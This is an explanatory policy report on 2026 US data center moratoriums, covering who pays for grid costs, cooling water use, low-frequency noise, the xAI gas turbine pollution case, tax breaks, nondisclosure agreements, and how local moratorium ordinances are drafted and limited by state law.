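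Pennsylvania's governor went further in August 2026 with an order that requires developers of data centers above 25 MW to pay the full capital cost of the power plants, transmission and local lines needed to serve them. But the order includes a slower permit route for projects that don't commit to its terms, so some developers may be able to avoid that requirement.

Federal protection for ratepayers is mostly voluntary so far. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with the Trump administration. According to American Affairs, they promised to pay for all the new power delivery equipment their data centers require and to "bring, build, or buy" the electricity they need. In July, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make ratepayer protections law.

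These measures work best for equipment that a utility builds for one identifiable customer, and they do less about costs that arise elsewhere on the grid. For example, owners of new power plants often have to pay for their own transmission upgrades, and Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against data centers, points out that this affects the prices they bid in the wholesale market. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that ratepayer advocates from five states complained that a federal order on large users in PJM did not address who pays for upgrades to the shared network.

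The largest gap in rules about who pays for grid equipment is that they don't address market prices. A data center can pay for every line and substation it needs and still raise its neighbors' bills, because its demand pushes up the price of power. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, households would pay 1.87 cents more per kilowatt-hour if data centers paid nothing toward new transmission, and 1.12 cents more if data centers paid for all of it. Charging data centers for transmission would therefore prevent less than half of the increase. Companies can reduce the rest by adding their own generation, if it starts running as soon as the data center does.

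PJM's market monitor wants data centers to buy capacity in a separate auction instead of the regular one, so that their demand no longer sets the price for everyone else. PJM itself proposed the plan that federal regulators mostly rejected in October. According to *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), from June 2027 PJM would have cut power during shortages to new users of 50 MW or more unless they had secured their own capacity. It would also have stopped buying capacity for those users, since it would not have had to serve them in an emergency.

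PJM's next capacity auction was due in December. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone it until PJM had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

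## Water, noise and air pollution

A data center's noise, exhaust and demand on local water mostly affect people nearby, so a local pause can protect them, whereas higher power prices spread across a whole grid. The evidence is strongest for gas turbines that run year-round and for water, because a large site can use up a town's spare supply on a hot day. Noise complaints are plausible but harder to verify, partly because the usual sound measurement gives little weight to a low-frequency hum.

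### How cooling uses water

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a typical large data center, in which a refrigeration machine called a chiller helps move the chips' heat to equipment outdoors. Most of the water loss happens there. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of air and part of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator also has to drain some water regularly and replace it. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, much like a car radiator, and evaporates no water.

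Developers often answer concerns about water by promising closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid. But the promise may cover only the liquid that cools the chips, and the site may still evaporate water outdoors. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana campus with a "closed-loop, liquid-cooled system" whose owner still secured 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. The campus, which Meta is building in the city of Lebanon, may not be able to run at full capacity until that supply is ready in 2031.

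A cooling system that is closed all the way to the outdoor air needs very little water. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water pipes of a 100 MW data center takes 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, about as much as three to eight homes use indoors in a year. San Angelo, Texas, requires closed loops and limits a site's yearly water intake to 3% of the loop's volume, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* (2026), a blog post by the cooling company Iceotope.

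Closed-loop cooling systems can still disrupt wastewater treatment when operators flush them. Iceotope reports that Cheyenne, Wyoming, stopped accepting the flushed water from data centers after bacteria traced to one campus disabled two water reclamation plants.

### Checking the daily figures

A data center's daily water use can be estimated by multiplying the electricity its computers use in a day by the liters of water the site consumes per kilowatt-hour. Computers drawing 100 MW all day use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a 100 MW data center could consume about 2 million liters (530,000 gallons) of water a day, according to the Washington Examiner, which implies about 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour.

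This rate is plausible, but actual rates vary widely. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, gives a modeled US average of 0.36 for 2023 and a much higher estimate for AI data centers. Han and colleagues calculated rates for five of the largest operators from the operators' 2024 reports. The table applies each rate to 100 MW of computers running all day.

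| Rate | Liters per kWh | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of five large operators, in Han and colleagues | 0.10 | 63,000 |
| US average, in Cooley and Shimabuku | 0.36 | 228,000 |
| Implied by the IEA figure | 0.83 | 530,000 |
| Highest of five large operators, in Han and colleagues | 1.36 | 862,000 |
| AI data centers, in Cooley and Shimabuku | 1.80 | 1,140,000 |

EPRI estimates that a 150 MW data center could consume 340,000 gallons of water a day, or 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour, the US average. The IEA figure of 2 million liters a day is more than twice as high per kilowatt-hour, possibly because it includes water used by power plants, though the Washington Examiner does not specify whether it does. Studies cited by Cooley and Shimabuku found that this indirect use is 2.4 to 12 times as large as use on the site. If the IEA figure includes both, the data center itself would use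 at most about 600,000 of the 2 million liters.

Researchers also disagree about how these rates will change. AI chips produce more heat in less space, and Cooley and Shimabuku attribute the high AI estimate to this. But Masanet notes that liquid-cooled AI racks may be able to run on coolant as warm as 45°C (113°F), which a dry cooler can supply even when the outside air is 40°C (104°F). Forecasts of the US average for 2030 range from 0.22 to 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. A national average could be several times too high or too low for a particular site, so a county needs the cooling design for its own site.

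### Why saving water can cost electricity

Evaporation removes heat using little electricity. Without it, chillers work harder in hot weather and fans move more air. Han and colleagues cite technology companies' figures showing that evaporative cooling cuts a data center's electricity demand by 25% to 35%, especially at summer peaks. The difference over a full year can be smaller. In Nevada, a mostly dry-cooled data center used 6% to 10% more electricity for the same computing load than an evaporatively cooled one with the same owner.

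Dry cooling also moves some water use to power plants because it needs more electricity. It saves about 2.15 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing but uses an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours, according to Down To Earth's *data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that generating 116 billion kilowatt-hours a year for 472 large data centers consumes 226 billion liters, or about 1.95 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating the extra electricity would consume 0.6 to 1.4 liters, or between a quarter and two-thirds of the water saved.

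That calculation is rough, because the power-plant estimate depends on how much reservoir evaporation researchers attribute to hydropower. Han and colleagues also note that power plants mostly use water that has not been treated for drinking, so dry cooling can relieve a town's supply even if it saves less water overall. But dry cooling may expose residents to more fan noise, and it requires more power from the grid on hot afternoons.

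### Local shortages and hot days

Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for only about 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that US public systems withdraw in 2030 if operators keep using water at 2024 rates. But water is costly to move over long distances, so spare supply in one state does little for a dry county in another. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu et al., 2026) estimates that a 250 MW data center in Phoenix would need 43% of the river water available during a drought, while the same data center at The Dalles, Oregon, on the Columbia River, would need almost none of the river water available there.

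Even a town beside a large river can run short of treated water. Google's data centers in The Dalles consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of the city's total, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026). Further growth there depends on expanding a reservoir on federal land, which requires federal review.

The hottest days matter most, because a water system has to meet demand on its busiest day. Ordinary users' peak demand is 1.5 to 2.5 times their average, but a data center's is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten. In Cooley and Shimabuku's data on 65 large facilities worldwide, the median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day. If its peak were six times that, it would need about 730,000 gallons on its busiest day. In the latest federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people had average spare treatment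 capacity of 680,000 gallons a day. A data center with modest annual use could therefore take all of a small town's spare capacity on its busiest day.

A much larger request came from a data center project in Newton County, Georgia, which asked for 6 million gallons a day. A representative of the local water authority responded, "we just don't have the water." Akinade and colleagues found that peak evaporation at ten US sites ranged from 0.2% to 134% of what the local utility could deliver in a day, so the strength of complaints about water supply depends on the location.

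Industry groups reply that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 Virginia study. That may be true of many smaller or dry-cooled sites, but Cooley and Shimabuku found that large data centers withdraw far more water than most commercial users. Their sample consists mainly of sites run by the biggest technology companies. Developers can also pay for new water supply, though building it can take years. One company committed up to $400 million to public water infrastructure for its Louisiana data centers.

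Residents often cannot check a developer's assurances about water use. According to Masanet, many large operators don't publish water use for individual sites. Han and colleagues found that they rarely disclose peak demand. The published figures that Cooley and Shimabuku collected omit each facility's size and don't show whether a figure covers one building or a whole campus. To plan its water system, a town needs to know the most water the site could draw in a day, which an annual total doesn't show.

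### Noise and the limits of decibel rules

Cooling fans run day and night and produce a rush of air and a hum. Chiller compressors add a steady tone. Diesel generators are louder, but they normally run only during tests and power failures. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power run continuously.

On the logarithmic decibel (dB) scale, an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, though most people hear it as roughly twice as loud. If one cooling unit produces 70 dB at a distance of 10 meters, 100 of them close together produce 90 dB at that distance, because a hundred times the energy adds 20 dB.

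In open air, sound from a compact source drops by 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The distance doubles five times between 10 and 320 meters, so the level falls by 30 dB to about 60 dB, roughly as loud as conversation. A single unit would produce 40 dB there. Without other noise control, the 100 units would have to be about a kilometer from the nearest home to meet a nighttime limit of 50 dB.

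At real sites, equipment may be spread over hundreds of meters, so the noise fades more slowly near the site. Buildings and hills block some of the sound. On a still night, warm air above cooler air can bend sound back toward the ground and carry it farther.

Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. The discount for a deep hum at 63 hertz is 26 dB, so a 70 dB hum counts as 44 dBA. If the rest of the site's noise measures 50 dBA, the hum raises the reading to just 51 dBA. The site would meet a 55 dBA limit even though neighbors could hear the hum clearly. The hum can be more noticeable indoors, since walls and windows block high-pitched sound better than low-pitched sound.

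Inspectors can detect the hum by measuring each frequency band separately or by using C-weighted decibels, which reduce the reading at 63 hertz by less than 1 dB. A C-weighted reading far above the A-weighted one indicates strong low-frequency noise. Communities that write noise limits and minimum distances during a moratorium can require both measurements.

Developers can reduce noise with enclosures, exhaust silencers and slower fans. Slowing a fan by 20% makes it about 5 dB quieter, but the site then needs more fans to move the same air. Sound walls are less effective against a low hum because a 63-hertz sound wave is more than five meters long and bends easily over a wall of similar height.

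In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines power a data center run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the plant, which residents hear inside their homes as a constant drone. Children in one family said it kept them awake at night. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents have also filed a proposed class action over the noise.

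These accounts are consistent with the effects of low-frequency noise, but they are testimony rather than measurements. The evidence is firmer in North Tonawanda, New York, where Iceotope reports that an operator was cited for exceeding noise limits. Residents can measure noise without the operator's help, unlike water use, but a phone app that reports only dBA gives little weight to low frequencies, as do most noise rules.

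### Diesel generators and gas turbines

Diesel exhaust from backup generators contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form smog. The generators rarely run, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, so their yearly emissions are usually limited. Federal rules allow them to run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance.

Forty 2.5 MW generators could back up a 100 MW data center. Federal standards allow large emergency engines to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. If all forty ran at full power for 20 hours a year, they would emit at most about 14 tons a year. Newer engines with catalytic controls would emit roughly 90% less nitrogen oxide. But in a long regional power failure, generators at many data centers could run at once for days.

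A gas turbine emits less nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour than an uncontrolled diesel engine, but a turbine that provides a data center's main power may run nearly all year. Its flame is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. Operators can remove most of them by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst.

More communities are likely to face this problem as developers turn to on-site gas power to avoid waiting for grid connections. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power could supply data centers worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

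### The turbines near Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought in the Southaven turbines because the grid could not supply its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, quickly enough. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it did not need air permits for them. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than a year.

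The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that the turbines violated the federal Clean Air Act. According to its complaint, at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). That is about 340 tons per 100 MW, more than 20 times as much as the diesel generators in the example above.

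The plant turned out to have twice as many turbines as the company had admitted. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the count in July, based on emails from regulators. Gaffney gives a later count of 69 turbines and a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. The nitrogen oxide figure is higher than the NAACP's original one but lower per megawatt, so the plant's larger capacity is enough to explain the increase. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

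xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's exemption. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the data center's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

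On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. She did not decide whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

A local pause on data centers might not have prevented the pollution, because the data center was in Tennessee and the power plant was in Southaven, Mississippi. A pause in Memphis would not have applied to the plant, and Southaven would have needed rules for the power plant itself.

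State records confirm that the plant has dozens of turbines, but the emissions figures are estimates of what they could release. Actual emissions depend on how long the turbines run and what pollution controls they have. Neighbors' exposure also depends on wind and distance, and only air monitoring near homes could measure it. A major air permit would normally have required an emissions estimate from xAI and a chance for public comment before construction. Because of the exemption, residents had neither when the turbines started running.

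## Jobs, tax breaks and secrecy

Developers offer a town construction work, a few dozen permanent jobs and a lot of tax revenue in return for a data center's noise and its demand for water and power. The tax revenue is the strongest part of the offer. Data centers supply about 40% of tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia. But tax breaks can cancel much of the gain, and residents often learn the terms late because officials have signed secrecy agreements.

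### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The most detailed job figures come from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor. A typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, about half of them contract workers. JLARC got these numbers from company representatives.

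If the site averages 750 construction workers over 15 months, they would do about 940 years of work, as much as the 50 permanent employees do in 19 years. Counting only permanent jobs therefore understates the employment, but the construction workers may live elsewhere, and they leave when the building is finished. A brief from George Mason University (2026) calls employment the most misused data center statistic, because each side quotes only the figure that suits it.

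Building unions have a stronger case than the jobs at a single site suggest, because their members move from one project to the next. According to a Minnesota House of Representatives handout on JLARC's findings, data centers make up a third to a half of the construction trades' current projects in Virginia and nearly two-thirds of their backlog. Electrical workers reported that one apprenticeship program had grown from 300 people to 500. If one town pauses construction, an electrician may only have to drive farther to work, but a statewide halt could reduce the work available.

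Estimates of the industry's total employment in Virginia vary widely. Operators that claimed the state's tax exemption reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). An industry study, PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), estimates 49,000 direct jobs there in 2024, more than five times as many. About 90% of the industry uses the exemption, so operators that don't claim it cannot explain the gap. PwC probably counts a broader set of businesses. Including suppliers and other indirect effects, PwC estimates 201,100 jobs, while JLARC estimates 74,000, most of them from construction.

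Even a few permanent jobs can matter to a town that has lost its main employer. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause because it made no exception for a data center at a closed paper mill. She expected the project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*.

### How property tax produces the revenue

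Many local governments tax a data center's computers as well as its building. Loudoun charges $0.805 per $100 of assessed value on real estate and $4.15 per $100 on equipment, according to Blue Ridge Leader. An owner therefore owes about $8 million a year on a $1 billion building and more than $41 million on $1 billion of new computers. Where a state exempts business equipment from property tax, the same campus brings in far less tax revenue.

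Loudoun expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). The county has spent money from data centers on schools and roads and cut property taxes by about 30% over the past decade, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). If the 30% refers to the tax rate, the owner of a house assessed at $700,000 pays about $2,400 a year less than at the old rate. Rising home values offset some of that saving. The average homeowner's bill was due to rise by $141 in 2026 even though the rate stayed the same.

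Other Virginia counties have gained too. Data centers paid Prince William County $293.7 million in 2024, up 77% in a year, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). About half came from real estate and half from equipment. The county has since raised its tax rate on computers from $4.15 to $4.50. Louisa County used its revenue to cut the personal property tax rate, and one official said the aim was to shift the burden from homeowners to business, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

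Few places can expect to do as well as Loudoun. JLARC found that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with fairly mature data center markets. Some localities had greatly reduced their tax rates on computers to attract data centers.

The revenue also shrinks unless companies keep buying equipment, because computers lose value quickly. According to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), data centers account for 45% of the county's local tax revenue and 69% of that year's growth in local tax revenue. The coalition wants the county to stop becoming more dependent on data centers and to use the excess revenue to reduce debt. Loudoun has set up a stabilization fund that it will fill mostly with data center taxes.

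Some residents would give up the tax revenue. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher in Loudoun, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers. That is understandable for someone who lives near one, because neighbors hear the noise but share the tax revenue with the whole county.

### One project with and without an abatement

A property tax abatement is an agreement to waive part of a company's property tax for a number of years. In a hypothetical example, a county charges Loudoun's actual tax rates on a data center with a $1 billion building and $2 billion of computers. The building keeps its value, while the assessed value of the computers falls each year by a fifth of their purchase price. The abatement waives half the tax on the computers.

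| Year | Tax without abatement | Tax with abatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $91 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $74 million | $41 million |
| 3 | $58 million | $33 million |
| 4 | $41 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $25 million | $16 million |
| Total | $289 million | $165 million |

The county gives up about $124 million over five years. If the company would have built there anyway, that money is lost. If it would have gone elsewhere, the county gains $165 million, minus what it spends on roads, fire protection and other services for the site. Officials rarely know which is true, and the company has a strong incentive to say it would build elsewhere.

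Even without an abatement, tax receipts fall almost three-quarters by year five, so a county that budgets on the first year's receipts will soon be short of money. Receipts recover when the company replaces its computers.

In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a $15 billion data center campus, voted to require voter approval for future data center tax incentives above $10 million.

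### What sales tax exemptions cost states

A sales tax exemption lets a data center buy servers, cooling equipment and sometimes electricity without paying sales tax. It can be worth as much as an abatement. Virginia's exemption saved operators about 5.9% of the price of their equipment in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the exemption would save $117 million on the $2 billion of computers in the example. The company saves again each time it replaces the computers.

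The cost to states has grown with the size of the projects. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2025. When the state renewed it in 2016, the forecast for 2021 was $56.6 million, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a critic of the exemption. The 2025 cost was about 34 times that forecast, though the institute describes it as 900 times the original estimate. Five companies received 82% of the benefit.

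Georgia's tax exemptions for data centers cost state and local governments an estimated $2.5 billion in 2026 (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, 2026). In Texas, the cost has passed $1 billion and could exceed $3 billion by 2029. Pennsylvania is on track to forgo nearly $2 billion by 2031, but it cannot say precisely how much each claim costs because in 2021 it replaced refunds with a waiver that it does not track (Direct Message News, *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031*, 2026).

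### Whether the exemptions pay for themselves

Virginia's tax exemption for data centers looks generous when judged only by permanent jobs. In fiscal year 2025, it cost about $1.2 million for each new job that operators reported, or $207,000 for each job in place.

JLARC's broader measure is more favorable. Each $1 million of the exemption supported 84 jobs and $6.1 million in personal income, according to a column in Cardinal News (2026) that urges caution about repeal. Only the state's grant programs did better. The 84 jobs must include construction and indirect employment, because operators report far fewer of their own. The column calls the income a "6.1-to-1 return", but that income goes to workers and business owners, and the state recovered only 48 cents in tax revenue for each dollar of the exemption.

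In Virginia, local governments receive most of the tax that data centers generate, while the state bears most of the cost of their tax exemption. The state's Department of Taxation estimates that data centers using the exemption in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.3 billion in taxes over five years, including $3.6 billion for local governments, compared with $3.2 billion in exemptions.

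These comparisons count the whole exemption as a cost. But if a data center would have gone to another state without it, Virginia lost nothing by not taxing its computers. In 2019, JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If that is right, even the state gains more from the exemption than it loses.

The result would hold even if the estimate were somewhat wrong. If every project had come without the exemption, the same data centers would have paid $8.6 billion in taxes instead of $5.3 billion. State and local governments together gain as long as less than about 62% of the investment would have come anyway. For the state budget alone, the limit is below 40%. Neither figure includes the cost of public services or local tax breaks, and the state did not check the data that operators reported.

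The 90% estimate predates the AI boom, and companies now compete for scarce power and land, so taxes may influence their choice of site less than they did in 2019. Ending exemptions could raise project costs by more than 7% (Collins, 2026, *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*). Some companies would move to avoid the increase, but others might pay it to get power sooner. A state is also less likely to lose projects as competing states end their own exemptions.

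The Data Center Coalition expects repealing tax breaks to drive investment away. Its vice president for state policy, Dan Diorio, called Washington State's partial repeal a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy", according to GeekWire (2026). Company representatives unanimously told JLARC that losing Virginia's exemption would hurt the state's ability to attract and keep data centers. This is weak evidence because they benefit from the exemption. Construction in the states that cut their tax breaks in 2026 will be a better test.

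As a compromise, JLARC suggested that Virginia offer a partial tax exemption from 2035, or sooner. Most of the economic benefit comes during construction, so the state gets less in return for exempting replacement computers later.

### The states that cut tax breaks in 2026

More than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their sales tax exemptions for data centers by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Most of the laws that passed removed part of a tax break or closed it to new projects.

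Washington acted first, ending its exemption for replacement equipment from July 1 but keeping it for new data centers. Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the exemption for new data centers too, which he expects to raise more than $25 million a year. Under Maine's law, data centers that open on or after August 1 no longer qualify for the state's property tax exemption for business equipment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Maine Excludes Data Centers From Business Equipment Property Tax Exemption* (2026).

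Arizona put a three-year freeze on new sales tax breaks, joining Ohio and Illinois, according to Tech Newsday's *Arizona freezes new data center tax breaks for three years* (2026). North Carolina began taxing data centers' electricity in August but still exempts their equipment, according to EY (2026).

Virginia's Senate wanted to fully repeal the state's tax exemption for data centers. The final budget kept the exemption and added a tax on data centers' electricity, the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until June 2028. A data center drawing 100 MW all year would owe about $9.6 million.

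In June, both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature passed language repealing the state's tax exemption for data centers, but the measure never reached the governor. New York also plans to repeal its exemption. In Wisconsin, both major-party candidates for governor supported ending the state's exemption, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026). Legislators had added the exemption to a budget after an identical bill failed to get a Senate hearing.

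### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that bars officials from sharing what a developer tells them. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had NDAs, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. Spotlight PA (2026) found through public records requests that Pennsylvania township supervisors, county commissioners and a state cabinet secretary had signed NDAs with developers including Amazon Web Services.

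Developers have ordinary business reasons for secrecy while they look for a site. Landowners may raise their prices if they know who is buying, and competitors may learn where a company plans to expand. Those reasons are much weaker once the developer controls the land and asks for public approval.

Early planning documents called a proposed 1.8-million-square-foot campus in Hermantown, Minnesota, "Project Loon", according to Route Fifty (2025). The project reached the permitting stage without residents knowing which company would use it or how much power and water it would need. Without those figures, they could not weigh the promised tax revenue against the project's effects on the grid and the town's water supply.

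Secrecy can also hurt developers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a lack of reliable information increases mistrust and makes communities more likely to resist. It recommends using a pause to gather data and negotiate community benefit agreements.

Few laws limit NDAs so far. Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills, but by late August only Delaware's had passed the legislature, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Minnesota's bill had a sponsor from each party and passed one committee without opposition. Nine Republicans on another committee then rejected it after two business groups testified, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*. Ferguson's proposal in Washington would bar state and local agencies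 from signing NDAs on data center projects and require operators to disclose their water and energy use.

Some local governments have limited the use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Big Rapids Township, Michigan, prohibits officials and employees from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Pima County, Arizona, allows NDAs, but they expire 90 days before a public vote, and the county must then disclose all the details. This lets a company keep its land search private while giving residents time to study the project before the vote.

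## How a local moratorium works, from proposal to new zoning rules

Whether a local moratorium stops a particular project depends mostly on which approvals it suspends. For example, a pause on new applications may not affect a project already under review.

### From trigger to vote

Most moratoriums start with a developer's proposal for a large campus. Officials discover that their zoning code doesn't mention data centers, or that the site's industrial zoning allows one by right. In Seattle, four companies approached the city's electric utility about five data centers with a combined demand of 369 MW. The city passed an emergency moratorium after reports of the plans came out in April, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*.

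The local government then needs a legal basis, usually either an interim zoning ordinance or a police power ordinance. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the list of allowed uses and must go through the same steps as any other zoning change. A police power ordinance suspends an activity, such as building data centers, to protect health and safety. It is quicker to adopt, but Bommarito warns that a court may strike it down if it really regulates land use. In many states only an ordinance can suspend an ordinance, so a pause adopted by resolution may be void. Georgia's counties can use resolutions because the state's high court does not treat a temporary moratorium as final legislative action.

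The text should also contain findings, which explain why the pause is necessary. North Carolina requires local governments to describe the problem and the alternatives they considered, list the approvals they are suspending, justify the end date and say what they will do during the pause. Bommarito analyzed 348 moratorium texts through April 2026, about 83% of them on data centers, and found that a quarter contained no findings. In about 65% of the texts, the local government said it intended to study the issue.

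About half of the texts cite environmental effects, and about half cite energy or the grid. Only 26% mention noise, although a local pause can do more about noise than about regional power prices.

States with moratorium statutes require at least one public hearing, and most states require newspaper notice 10 to 30 days beforehand. A simple majority can usually adopt the moratorium. But the notice period gives developers time to file applications, so some states let officials act faster. Washington allows the hearing to be held up to 60 days after the vote, and Ohio cities can skip the usual three readings if a supermajority declares an emergency.

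### What the text covers

The table shows the usual terms in Bommarito's 348 texts.

| Part | Most common choice | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a data center | None (59%) | By function (20%), grouped with related uses (14%), by size (8%) |
| Size threshold | None | 500 to 10,000 square feet, or 2 to 20 MW |
| Approvals suspended | All approvals (22%) or building permits (21%) | Site plans, special use permits, rezonings |
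| Exemptions | None (77%) | Approved projects (9%), existing operations (6%), earlier applications (5%) |
| Length | 12 months | Mostly 6 to 12 months; a few last 45 days or two years, and 8% have no end date |
| Extension clause | None | Present in 17% |

If a moratorium does not define "data center", a developer can argue that its building is a "server farm" or "colocation center" and is not covered. Some local governments prevent this by defining data centers by what they do, or by including cryptocurrency mines and other data processing in the same moratorium.

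A size threshold exempts small server rooms, but it also encourages developers to build just below it, for example at 4,999 square feet when the limit is 5,000. Thresholds have varied widely since April. In September, Mattoon, Illinois, paused data centers larger than 21,780 square feet (half an acre), according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The pause extends 1.5 miles beyond the city limits, where Mattoon also has zoning authority. County pauses, by contrast, often cover only land outside incorporated cities.

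### How state law limits the length

California has one of the strictest state laws on local moratoriums. A city or county can adopt an interim ordinance without the usual notice and hearing, but its governing body must find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The ordinance also needs a four-fifths vote, so two opponents on a five-member council can block it.

The ordinance expires after 45 days unless the council extends it, first by 10 months and 15 days and then by one more year, for a total of two years. Each extension requires notice, a hearing and another four-fifths vote. The council must also issue a written progress report ten days before the ordinance expires. Bommarito notes that a council can use this procedure only once in each two-year cycle.

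A city may find it harder to prove an immediate threat than to win the votes for an emergency moratorium. A California appeals court ruled in 2019 that inquiries and meetings before a formal application do not amount to such a threat. A city that has heard only rumors of a data center may therefore struggle to justify the moratorium.

Other states allow longer first terms, as Bommarito's survey shows.

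| State | First term | Longest total |
|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 2 years |
| Maine | 180 days | No cap, if the town shows progress |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No cap |
| Wisconsin | 12 months | 18 months |
| Minnesota | 12 months | About 30 months |
| South Dakota | 1 year | 2 years |
| Vermont | 2 years | Renewable |

Wisconsin's moratorium statute does not authorize county boards to adopt moratoriums. New Jersey prohibits nearly all development moratoriums, with narrow exceptions such as a danger to health that a qualified professional has certified in writing. Towns there have adopted data center moratoriums anyway, which could be vulnerable in court.

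In states without a statute, judges decide whether a pause is reasonable. No Michigan appellate court has upheld a pause longer than six months, but many Michigan communities have adopted longer ones. South Lyon raised its pause from six months to 12 to match nearby Northville's (Rajkovic, 2026, *City of South Lyon Adopts 12-Month Moratorium on Data Center Applications*). In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled that 32 months of pauses near Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking of property, but it advised special skepticism about pauses longer than a year.

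### Extensions and replacement rules

A well-designed moratorium has a clause that ends it as soon as the new rules take effect, but only 13.5% of the moratorium texts Bommarito examined include one. Mason, Michigan, included one in its 90-day moratorium, which ended in less than five weeks when the city created a "Technology Innovation" zoning district.

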